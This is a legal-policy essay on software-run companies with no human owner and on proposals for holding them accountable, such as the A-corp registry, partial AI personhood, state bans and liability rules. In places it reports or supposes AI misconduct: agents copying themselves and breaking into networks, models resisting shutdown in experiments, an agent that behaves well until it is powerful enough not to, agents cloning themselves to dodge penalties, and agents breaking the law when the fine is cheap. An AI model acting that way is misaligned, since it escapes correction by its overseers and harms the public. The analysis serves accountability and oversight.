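An algorithmic entity has no owner and no human manager, and in LoPucki's criminal examples nobody knows that software controls it. These features can occur separately. A nonprofit corporation without members has no owner, but its human directors can go to prison. The lack of an owner is a real loss because nobody can bring a derivative suit, but it doesn't make the organisation ruthless or impossible to deter.

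Replacing the managers with software matters more, because all three of LoPucki's reasons for fearing the exclusion of humans depend mainly on what makes the decisions. An owner who can still dismiss the software has money to lose and may face prosecution if she knowingly lets a crime continue. This restores some deterrence, but much less if she never looks at the accounts.

Anonymous companies are dangerous even when humans run them. People already use them to launder money, pay bribes and finance terrorism, as LoPucki himself emphasises. By contrast, if a company openly declared that software ran it and kept its money in a known bank, a court could freeze the account and the state could dissolve the company. Most of his assassination example depends on secrecy. The lack of a human matters mainly later, when investigators have followed the money through every layer of companies and find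 nobody to arrest.

An algorithmic entity still needs people to sign forms, appear in court and deliver goods, and prosecutors may be able to find and threaten them. LoPucki reports that front men for criminal companies usually confess when the police confront them. Prosecuting people who knowingly worked for a criminal program would make it harder for the program to hire. But a nominee who has only received instructions by email may not know that they came from software, and may have little to tell the police.

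### Bayern's answer

In 2019 Bayern quoted LoPucki's warning about human survival as an example of "honest horror" and left the benefits and dangers of software-controlled companies for another time. He was replying mainly to Scherer, who had argued that courts would refuse to recognise such companies. Bayern wrote that abuse by a robot's company would be "a separate matter", and that lawmakers should debate how to deal with the abuse itself. The state could still regulate or dissolve the company, and injured people could still sue it.

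This is a good answer to Scherer, because a statute can permit something harmful, but it doesn't answer LoPucki, who largely agrees that the law permits these companies and doubts that any response to the abuse would work. Bayern and LoPucki both cite New York Times reporting on anonymous LLCs that buy expensive property. Bayern uses it to show that people can object to what some LLCs do without calling the LLC statutes absurd. LoPucki cites it as evidence of how little officials know about the companies they register, and he mentions an anonymous LLC that built a $100 million house that blatantly violated building regulations.

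Two years later, Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* called such companies "unlikely to be intractable or dangerous", though he accepts that widespread use would put pressure on the legal system. He blames science fiction for much of the fear, and jokes that a hostile AI is hardly going to conquer humanity "by buying houses". That is a fair point about the robot homeowner in his own example, but LoPucki is worried about an entity that launders ransom money, which could do more with the proceeds than buy property. Bayern also gives examples of useful companies, such as a charity whose software awards grants on terms the donor fixed in advance. LoPucki had included much the same kind of charity in his list of motives, so the two agree that some of these companies would do good.

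Bayern and LoPucki have also come to agree that such companies would be hard to stop. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’* (2021), Bayern said that regulators would struggle to prevent ownerless companies because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up. This is close to what LoPucki calls dispersion and mobility. In 2019, Bayern had noted that a founder could invent a member and put the false name on the forms. That is a problem for LoPucki's remedy, which is disclosure. LoPucki accepts that it would achieve little unless governments checked the identity documents and asked whether the named person was plausibly in control.

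### Later work on the same danger

*Human Indignity* (2018) considers what the legal route described by Bayern and LoPucki would mean for human dignity as well as safety. It stresses that founders may be able to give software legal personhood without persuading a legislature or a court, so the public may never get a chance to object.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites LoPucki on the risk that software could act through companies beyond the effective reach of regulators. It explains that because an AI system cannot be jailed, lawyers currently trace everything it does to a legal person, and from there to a human. In an algorithmic entity, they can trace the system's actions to a company but not to a human behind it.

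*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is more concerned with people. It argues that legal personality for AI systems could let humans "hide behind synthetic fronts", and that limited liability already creates enough trouble of this kind. LoPucki anticipates part of this in his fifth motive, but the founder he describes really does give up control. A dishonest founder could claim to have left while secretly keeping control, and an investigator might be unable to tell the difference. There would then be a human to punish, if the investigator could prove that the founder was still in control.

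Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI systems and ultimately owned by humans. LoPucki feared that software would hide behind a company's identity, whereas Arbel and colleagues want companies to give AI systems a lasting identity so that courts can connect the systems' actions to particular owners. Whether a company hides or exposes the software would then depend largely on whether officials know who owns the company.

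## The view that AI agents should have a company of their own

LoPucki showed how easily software could gain control of a company, and concluded that governments should forbid it. Other writers accept much of his evidence but think governments should offer AI agents companies of their own, on terms the state sets. Like Bayern, they assume that agents will do business anyway and that injured people will need somebody to sue. A company also gives the state something to tax, inspect and shut down.

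### From *Science* to Delaware

Gervais and Nay (2023) argued for this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in the journal *Science*. "Interspecific" means between species. They wrote that entities no human directs might soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject, by way of memberless companies. They proposed "wrapping" powerful AI in a legal form rather than banning its development, so that legal action would have a defined target.

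They also wanted researchers to train agents in the letter and spirit of the law, and to build separate AI compliance agents. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* quotes their view that too much innovation and money were at stake for anyone to halt AI development. In a companion article for general readers, they suggested that an AI running an LLC would have an incentive to learn and obey the law if it had to keep the company insured, since businesses usually require one another to carry liability insurance. This is a practical idea, because an insurer can refuse cover before anybody is hurt. But it depends on someone asking to see the policy, which people don't do when they buy a sandwich from a machine.

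*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, May 2026) seems to take a different approach. It treats an AI system as an agent without legal personality and attributes its conduct to the people or companies that deploy it. US law already does this for contracts. It enforces deals that software makes without human review, because the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. One section is titled "Why Personhood Is the Wrong Solution". The law firm Jones Walker quotes Gervais and Nay's summary: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target."

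Seven weeks later, Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose draft law awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. The two positions are formally compatible, since the company would be the legal person and the AI would only manage it, but they can make different parties liable. If an established catering firm deploys an agent that buys bad sandwiches, ordinary attribution makes the firm liable, with all its assets at risk. If the firm puts the agent in an AIC, it would normally lose only what it invested in that company, unless it had underfunded the company or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. An ordinary LLC already offers similar protection, but an AIC would add an activity log and officials who can suspend it.

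Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run business would probably fail. They write that if the United States offers no legal form that holds such business accountable, it will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They offer no evidence for this, although LoPucki's work on how easily companies change jurisdiction gives it some support. A voluntary form of company will mostly attract people who don't mind being monitored, and an operator who would go offshore to escape a ban might also do so to escape logging and funding requirements.

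Nay has a commercial interest in lawmakers accepting the proposal, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the AIC framework. Norm Ai (2024) described its business as turning regulations into AI agents that decide whether something complies. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), each AIC would need guardrails encoded into it before deployment, which is close to what Norm Ai sells. Nay (2026), in *The Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents*, wrote that the company was planning for AI agents to run much of the economy. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

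### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues have no such product to sell, and they give a more detailed reason for the same general idea. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets the Claude app speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and works with several small Qwen models and the Alexa in her home. (Claude, GPT and Qwen are AI models from three different companies.) Three months later, two FBI agents visit her. Her network has been using nearby connections, including a defence contractor's, which an AI agent had entered with default passwords. The Qwen agents no longer exist. A "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" apparently approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

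Investigators need to find a human who may be responsible, which the article calls "thin" identification. They may also need "thick" identification, which means picking out the agent itself, as something that lasts and has consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, people can sue Wal-Mart, and the law can also punish the employee, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. Like Wal-Mart, an AI agent's owner may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have had no idea what the agent was about to do.

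Punishing the wrong agent achieves nothing. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always punishes Anna. Betty can do as she likes if she doesn't care about Anna. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models treat copies of themselves as a form of survival.

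### How an A-corp would work

Under the proposed algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", the law does not need to count agents. AI agents run the company and identifiable humans own it. The founders must disclose who owns it, and a change of ownership takes effect only when someone records it publicly.

The company acts through digital signatures. Its owner gives a managing agent a private key, a secret code for signing on the company's behalf. The manager can then spend the company's money, make contracts and settle lawsuits. It can also give other agents limited permissions, called tokens (unrelated to the tokens of a DAO). If the vending business were an A-corp, its manager might let one copy read the stock levels and let another order up to $100 of sandwiches at a time. A public registry would let the supplier's computer check the signature and the limit almost instantly, and reject an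 order for $500.

Anything an agent does with a valid key or token counts as the company's act. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of her job, but an A-corp can't, because the law recognises no separate agent to blame. Investigators could also use the signatures to trace the sandwich order through the token and the manager's key to the company and its owner, even if the copy of the agent that placed it existed for only ten seconds.

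This works well for purchases and contracts, where the other side can insist on a signature, but less well for the break-in that opens the article. A router with a default password doesn't require a company's credentials, so an agent could break in without signing anything, and the company's signed records would not show the break-in.

Arbel and colleagues would initially give owners limited liability, though they accept that experience might justify more liability, and even unlimited liability. They argue that making an owner pay for harm she couldn't have prevented deters nobody, and that the protection would encourage people to register. Courts could still hold an owner liable if she underfunded the company, mixed its money with her own or ordered the wrongdoing. Watson (2024) starts from the opposite presumption in *Artificial Persons in the AI Age*, arguing that shareholders should be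 liable for the harm companies do, whether directors or algorithms govern them, because shareholders create companies, ultimately control them and take the profits.

Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car never chose to deal with it, some agents will present false credentials, and some customers would rather not know who is selling. The law would have to require agents to register before doing significant business, and require the businesses they deal with to check that they have. They answer LoPucki's worry about permissive jurisdictions by pointing to chokepoints such as access to US markets and to computing power. But if governments can control these chokepoints well enough to force agents to register, they might also be able to enforce a ban, which weakens the claim that prohibition is hopeless. Registration would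 probably still be easier to enforce than a ban, because honest businesses would gain by complying.

### Why they expect the agents to organise themselves

An A-corp would do little for thick identification if its agents had conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues rely here on what they call the resource constraint thesis, the idea that an agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal and computing power to run at all. The managing agent therefore has a reason to protect the company's money and to share control only with agents whose goals match its own.

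In one example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy compare taxi prices and give it more authority only as it proves reliable. A manager that trusts the wrong agent may lose the company's money, and the company then fails because it can't buy computing power. Over time, the surviving companies should be those whose agents work towards consistent goals, so a penalty on the company would influence the agents that make its decisions.

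Human firms do work somewhat like this, but learning from failure can be slow. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a self-published critique from 2026, objects that this selection puts a price on harm after it happens instead of preventing it, and that a compulsory system of A-corps would be hard to undo. The paper would still keep the registry. That seems sensible, because the registry could help investigators even if the prediction about how agents will organise themselves is wrong.

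### Personhood in parts

Every A-corp must have a human owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider what to do when nobody can find an AI's human owner. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that an entity owes to others and that others owe to it. A society can divide this bundle, much as property law can let someone use land but not sell it. It could make an AI answerable in court without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

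Ships already have some of the bundle of rights and duties that makes up legal personhood. A ship can't sign a contract, but a court can arrest it and sell it to pay a claim, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has a different part of the bundle. It became a legal person in 2017, and its status rests mainly on the duties people owe to it. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor.

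The simplest approach would be to require every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor, which Leibo and colleagues say could be either an owner or a guardian. An owner holds the AI as property and can generally sell or destroy it. A guardian manages the AI's affairs under a fiduciary duty, as a board does for a corporation, and gives the courts someone to deal with. Under guardianship, the AI becomes a limited legal person, and the guardian owes loyalty to the AI, not to the people the AI might injure.

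Leibo and colleagues think neither kind of sponsor, owner or guardian, is enough. A sponsor may escape liability by arguing that she didn't control or foresee what the AI did. There may also be no sponsor to find. Their main example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. It could be providing a legitimate service, such as settling a certain kind of dispute for businesses that trust it and keep using it. They would let courts proceed against such an AI directly, by seizing its working funds or "arresting" its core software.

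When an owner dies, their property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state, so it is seldom left without an owner. Hidden owners are a harder problem, as is open-source software with many contributors and nobody in charge. Giving the AI a legal status would help victims in those cases only if a court could seize its money or the computers it runs on, just as suing a ship works partly because the ship has to come into port, where it can be seized.

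### Whether the agent has anything to lose

All these proposals face the objection that a fine deters only an actor that cares about its assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to act in ways that tend to achieve its goal and register that losing the company's money would get in the way, which doesn't require fear. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties, but the article gives no figures from it. Nay reports that experts' ratings of how purposefully Anthropic's models behave rose from 7.39 for a 2024 model to 9.48 for a 2026 one. Those ratings came from his own company's research, and an agent can pursue a goal very persistently without being careful with money.

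The reply is strongest for an agent with a long-term goal and a well-funded company. Suppose the vending company has $50,000, and its agent could save $10,000 by skipping refrigeration checks, with a one in ten chance of causing $2 million in injuries. The expected harm is $200,000. But the company can lose only the $60,000 it would then have, so its expected loss is $6,000, which is less than the $10,000 it saves. An agent with years of work ahead of it might value staying in business enough to do the checks anyway, but nobody can be sure that it would.

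Compulsory capital or insurance would improve the incentive. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with. The fund also capped the owner's liability. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. With $2 million at stake, the vending company would no longer have reason to skip the checks.

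Money gives much less control over an agent that can achieve its goal in a single act, because the agent may not need the company afterwards. Arbel and colleagues say they will address catastrophic one-off harm and criminals who switch identities, but they discuss neither in their section of replies. They do discuss an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They answer that an A-corp would accumulate its wealth where the state could see and confiscate it, that a lawful way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from. Confiscation is a good answer while the agent is weak enough for a court to enforce its orders, but the worry is about an agent that has become too powerful for that.

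Arbel and colleagues concede another difficulty in a footnote. If the agent's goals differ from those of the company's human owner, she could take all the company's money as dividends and close it, and the agent would have little reason to protect assets it might never get to use. They suggest that a sensible owner might pay a successful agent a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. That might restore the incentive, but the owner would be deliberately funding goals she doesn't share.

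Leibo and colleagues see uses for penalties beyond deterrence. A penalty can also take a faulty AI out of service or correct its behaviour, and seizing a company's money can compensate victims even if the loss doesn't deter the agent. But an agent under penalty could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. The researchers suggest tying each AI to a lasting identity and a deposit that it forfeits for violations. Alternatively, an agent could be allowed to operate only within an organisation and under a supervisor, both of which would suffer if it caused harm. Either system would need registrars who could recognise a returning offender, and providers of AI models who refused to serve an agent without valid credentials, but anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computers doesn't need such a provider.

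## The view that a human must stay answerable

By skipping refrigeration checks, the vending company's agent would save $10,000 and put at risk only what the company owns. A human manager who skipped the same checks would risk her job and her reputation, and perhaps prison if a customer died. She might also refuse because she doesn't want to poison anybody. These reasons don't depend on how much money the company has, so they still restrain her when the company could never pay for the harm.

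Much of the law's effect comes from threatening to take away things that people can't replace, such as years of freedom or a professional licence. An accountant who loses her licence can't return as a new copy with a clean record, as software might. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists policing, criminal punishment, licensing, professional discipline, contracts and courts among the things that keep conduct lawful, and accepts that none of them is enough alone. If software makes every decision, most of these have nobody to act on, and the threat of losing money is nearly the only deterrent left.

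Employees also make wrongdoing harder. A firm that knowingly sells spoiled food needs its drivers and bookkeepers to keep quiet, and any of them can resign or call an inspector. A company staffed by copies of one AI agent may have no one who would do either.

The argument is that taking every human out of a company removes several deterrents at once and puts little in their place. It doesn't assume that people are dependable, since many companies run by people have broken the law. Gervais and Nay might answer that an agent trained to follow the law could behave better than a manager who fears punishment. That may turn out to be true of some agents, but they can be trained this way without giving up the deterrents, and an owner who must pay for an agent's mistakes has more reason to train it well.

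### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first US law of this kind in 2022. According to the law professor Matthew Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owns itself and brothels staffed by robots. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood".

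Utah followed with the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and plants. The code defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", so the ban covers the kind of status a corporation has as well as the kind a human has. It would probably stop a Utah court from adopting Leibo and colleagues' proposal to proceed directly against an ownerless AI.

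Many of these laws began in reaction to campaigns for animals and rivers. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later a state representative introduced a bill against nonhuman personhood that also covered AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven categories.

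Accountability has become a more prominent reason since then. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not pass the Senate, as High Plains Public Radio reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 to prevent people from escaping criminal responsibility by blaming an AI system, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

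Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026. Its sponsors complained that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the law only clarifies that "person" in the Tennessee Code doesn't include AI, software or machines, according to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy. North Dakota's 2023 law is also just a definition. Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, although The Regulatory Review counts the law among the bans. The original version would have denied personhood to corporations as well.

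The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further than any of these. It would deny AI systems personhood, bar them from owning property and void any appointment of an AI system as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company. The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and calling the system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* uses much of the same wording.

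The technology industry group TechNet opposed the Ohio bill at its third committee hearing on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469*. The bill's sponsor, Claggett, chairs that committee. A year later he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, News 5 Cleveland reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers had until mid-December 2026 to pass any bills.

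Ohio's bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient", which does nothing for accountability, since the law treats corporations as persons even though they aren't sentient either. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It suggests Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years unless the legislature renewed it, which would still have kept companies from blaming their software in the meantime.

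### Laws that require human directors

Company law has older rules that require a human in certain roles. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person, meaning a human. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on the blog California Corporate & Securities Law. Neither an AI agent nor a company it controls can sit on such a board.

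That rule matters only if the company has a board. A Delaware charter can omit one, as LoPucki's did for BA 230 Corporation. Section 141(a) then lets the charter give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and does not specify that they must be human.

The natural-person rule also covers only corporations, and an LLC doesn't need a board. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said in 2025 that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. That does little to block Bayern's method, in which a human founder starts the company and then leaves.

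### California's bar on blaming the AI

Some defendants have tried to blame their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

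The law firm Baker Botts traces the idea to a 1979 IBM remark that a computer can't be accountable. It describes the prohibition as narrow. The statute removes one defence but doesn't make anybody automatically liable, so the injured person still has a good deal to prove. If the forty customers sue the designer of the vending agent in California, she can't argue that the agent chose the bad supplier by itself. She can still argue that she took reasonable care, that something else made them ill, or that she couldn't have foreseen the harm.

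Foreseeability could become the main point of dispute, because a designer can often say honestly that she had no idea what the agent would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* responds by citing decisions from several common-law countries, where courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. The paper argues that published cases already show agents exceeding their instructions and doing things that nobody could undo, so people who deploy agents should expect such harm and accept an agent's unpredictability as part of the risk. If Californian courts agree, the defence will protect fewer people than it first appears to.

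It remains unclear which of several people and companies would be answerable. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, concluded in 2026 that accountability "generally runs to the company and its people". An ordinary business has both, but an ownerless company may have no people to hold accountable.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The laws described so far mostly operate after something has gone wrong. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which *Law at the Speed of AI* set out in November 2026, would check an agent's authority before it acts. It treats the agent as a "legal object", closer to a registered vehicle than to a company. It works roughly like this:

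1. The organisation that wants to use an agent enters it in an independent public registry, which ties it to one or more identified legal persons.
2. The organisation attaches a "smart legal instrument" to the agent. This is a legal document that software can apply, and it sets out what the agent may do and which laws govern its work.
3. Whenever the agent tries to do something the document covers, a program called a legal interlock checks the act against the document and enforces the result.
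4. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents a credential that shows what authority it has and where that authority comes from.
5. A separate system records the agent's legal status, and withdrawing its authority works as a "legal kill switch".

Suppose the vending company's document allows orders only from suppliers with a current food-safety certificate. An agent that found a cheaper supplier without one could not order from it. The A-corp's signatures would show that the agent was allowed to spend the money, but the interlock could also apply the food-safety rule to the purchase.

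This arrangement exists partly because a manager can't approve thousands of decisions an hour. Instead, she writes her judgment into the document in advance and answers for what she wrote. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that no responsible director could deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. A director who did so would have trouble claiming later that she had been careful. The paper also opposes letting the companies that build AI agents run the registry, because nobody should judge their own case.

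The paper acknowledges that the benefits would depend on how many organisations joined. An unregistered agent has no interlock and no document to consult. Organisations could press others to register their agents by refusing to deal with unregistered ones. Some banks have already begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because nobody has settled who is liable when one goes wrong. Simulations comparing the architecture with existing safeguards were still running when the paper appeared, so there is no evidence yet of how much harm the architecture would prevent.

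### When the legal person is a company run by software

All of these measures face the difficulty that the vending agent doesn't need to be a legal person if it controls a company that already is one.

The bans on AI personhood leave this gap open. Idaho's even states that it doesn't revoke the status of corporations and other business entities that state law already recognised. In an article that Liebman cites, Linda Halsey argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. A judge would be unlikely to find such a conflict, because the statute denies personhood to the software, which is separate from the corporation. A Utah judge could perhaps decide that treating a memberless company as a person amounts to recognising personhood in the AI that runs it, but the text of Utah's ban doesn't require that reading.

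Tennessee's definition might have slightly more effect, because if a company statute allows any "person" to be a manager, software can't be one. But under Bayern's method, the operating agreement adopts the software's decisions as the company's own, without appointing the software to any position.

Ohio's bill comes closest to closing the gap, because a court could treat an agent that makes all of a company's decisions as filling a "similar role" to a manager's. But a founder could avoid this by forming the company in Virginia, since the internal affairs doctrine would ordinarily leave the question of who manages the company to Virginia law. Ohio's bill also allows the "owner" who must answer for harm to be a "corporation, or other legally recognized entity". If the vending company owns its agent, the forty customers would again be suing a company with $50,000.

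The bill would sometimes extend liability up a chain of companies. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a parent company or key stakeholder would be liable only if the injured person showed that somebody deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that somebody used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while sheltering behind layers of companies. Even then, the company at the top of the chain might have no human in it.

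California's statute doesn't stop software from running a company, but it may apply to the person who set up the arrangement. A founder who wrote or modified the vending agent is still someone who "developed" or "modified" it after she withdraws from the company. The customers would have to find her and prove their case, but she couldn't use as a defence the claim that the agent had acted on its own.

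The Autonomy Under Law Architecture has the same loophole as Ohio's bill, because the "identified legal persons" in its registry needn't be human, so the vending company could register its own agent. Requiring at least one named human for each registered agent would be an easy change, but it wouldn't settle what that human does.

### Whether a liable figurehead would supervise

Requiring a company to name a human may achieve very little. A founder can pay a stranger $500 a year to sign whatever the AI agent sends, and some of the nominee directors LoPucki describes sat on thousands of boards.

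Supporters of a human requirement can reply that nominees are cheap because they risk so little. Suppose the nominee owns a house worth $300,000, and the law makes her pay whatever the vending company can't. The skipped refrigeration checks carried a one in ten chance of causing $2 million in injuries, so her expected loss is $30,000, or sixty years of fees. She would be foolish to sign without seeing the temperature records and having a way to switch off the machines. She might demand a much higher fee or insurance, and an insurer would want to see the records too.

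This is a good reply, but it depends on liability that most company law doesn't impose. Directors aren't ordinarily liable for their company's debts, and they are liable for its wrongs only if they took part in them or were careless themselves. Ohio's bill might change that for some people, because its definition of an owner includes any natural person who "exercises authority over an AI system", and owners must supervise systems that could endanger the public. But a figurehead who did nothing could say that she never exercised any authority. A law aimed at figureheads would have to impose the duty on whoever holds the post, whether or not they exercise any authority.

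A rule that a human must stay answerable would also have to deal with founders who choose a nominee with no savings, or one who lives where the customers can't easily sue. The threat of prison works on people without money, but prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant knew about the danger or recklessly ignored it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether whoever deploys an agent should be liable regardless of fault, but warns that without practical ways to manage and insure the risk, such a rule would discourage people from using agents at all. Some supporters of a human requirement might accept that for dangerous work, but it seems excessive for low-risk work such as running a vending machine.

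Finally, somebody has to be able to sue the figurehead. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors of an ice-cream maker proceed after a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety, a failure close to that of a negligent figurehead at the vending company. But he was suing on the company's behalf, and an ownerless company has no shareholder to do that. Its figurehead would have much more reason to check the refrigerators if the law let customers or the state sue her directly.

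## Could an ownerless organisation pursue ends that harm people?

The forty customers fell ill because a company with an ordinary business bought bad sandwiches. A founder could also give an ownerless company an aim that would hurt people even if everything went to plan, and company law would do little to stop her from registering it.

### What "any lawful purpose" permits

Delaware lets a corporation pursue "any lawful business or purposes". Its LLC statute allows any lawful business, purpose or activity except banking, whether or not the company seeks a profit, and the uniform LLC act is similarly broad. Early nineteenth-century charters usually named a single business, such as running a canal, and courts could refuse to enforce a contract that fell outside it. That rule often hurt people who dealt honestly with a company but hadn't read its charter, and legislatures gradually abandoned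 it. Today a founder can state the company's purpose in a standard phrase, and no official asks what she plans to do with the company.

A purpose is lawful if no law forbids it, which is a much lower standard than being harmless. Selling cigarettes to adults is lawful, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking. In a state without a price-gouging law, the vending company could triple the price of water during a heatwave. It could also spend its surplus on a campaign against food-safety inspections. The founder in LoPucki's example, who leaves money to promote her racial prejudices, would mostly be within the law too, because the US Constitution protects that kind of speech.

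Legislators leave some harmful conduct legal for good reasons. A well-run business harms its rivals, and many people would rather take a risk than have the state ban it. But legislators also leave some conduct legal because hardly anybody would engage in it. In most US states, a stranger who sees someone drowning has no legal duty to call for help, and this rarely matters because nearly everyone would call. An agent that did only what the law required would exploit every gap of this kind, or fall into it unintentionally.

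### The limits on a lawful purpose

Regulators can act against a company whoever owns it. Health inspectors could shut down the vending machines, and a court could order the company to stop selling a product. Tort law also covers businesses with lawful aims, so the forty customers wouldn't need to show that the company meant harm. However, inspectors and courts usually step in after a danger has become visible, and the company can't pay more in damages or fines than it has.

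The duty of loyalty also forbids managers from knowingly making the company break the law for profit. The judge in the Delaware case *In re Massey Energy* (2011) wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The case followed an explosion that killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia, and shareholders alleged that the company's leaders had put production ahead of mine-safety law.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, however, argued in 1982 that managers should break some regulatory laws when the profit exceeds the penalty, because the penalty is the price that lawmakers have set. An AI agent instructed only to maximise profit might well behave as they recommended. The Delaware rule would still forbid this, but an ownerless company has no shareholder to enforce the rule.

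The state can also try to end the company's existence. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter, or cancel an LLC's certificate, for abuse of its powers. The uniform LLC act lets a court dissolve a company whose activities are all or nearly all unlawful, but only if a member applies. A memberless company would have nobody who could apply, so the state would need some other power to dissolve it.

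Courts are reluctant to dissolve an organisation. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, alleging that its executives had spent its money on themselves. In 2022 a judge dismissed the request for dissolution because the allegations didn't describe the kind of public harm that would justify a "corporate death penalty". He was also concerned about the association's members, who had done nothing wrong. A judge might hesitate less over a vending company with no members. But the state would still have to prove a serious abuse, and lawful damage may not count as one.

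### What human owners add

Owners could prevent some of the harm that the law does not. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders care about things besides money, and that many would give up some profit to stop their company doing damage. One of their examples was Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. If a local family owned the vending company, they might take the sandwiches out of the machines simply because they knew some of the customers.

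Owners can also make a company more dangerous. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues estimated that private equity firms' purchases of American nursing homes raised the death rate among short-stay patients by about a tenth. Such firms typically aim to resell a business at a profit within several years. Nonprofit homes, which have no owners to pay, look better on the whole. In a 2009 *BMJ* review of 82 studies of nursing homes, Vikram Comondore and colleagues found that every statistically significant comparison favoured the nonprofits in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in only three.

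Foundation-owned companies are an even closer comparison, because they compete in ordinary markets. Industrial foundations, which are nonprofits with no owners of their own, control businesses such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose asked whether companies need owners, and found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as others. Thomsen and colleagues later found, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

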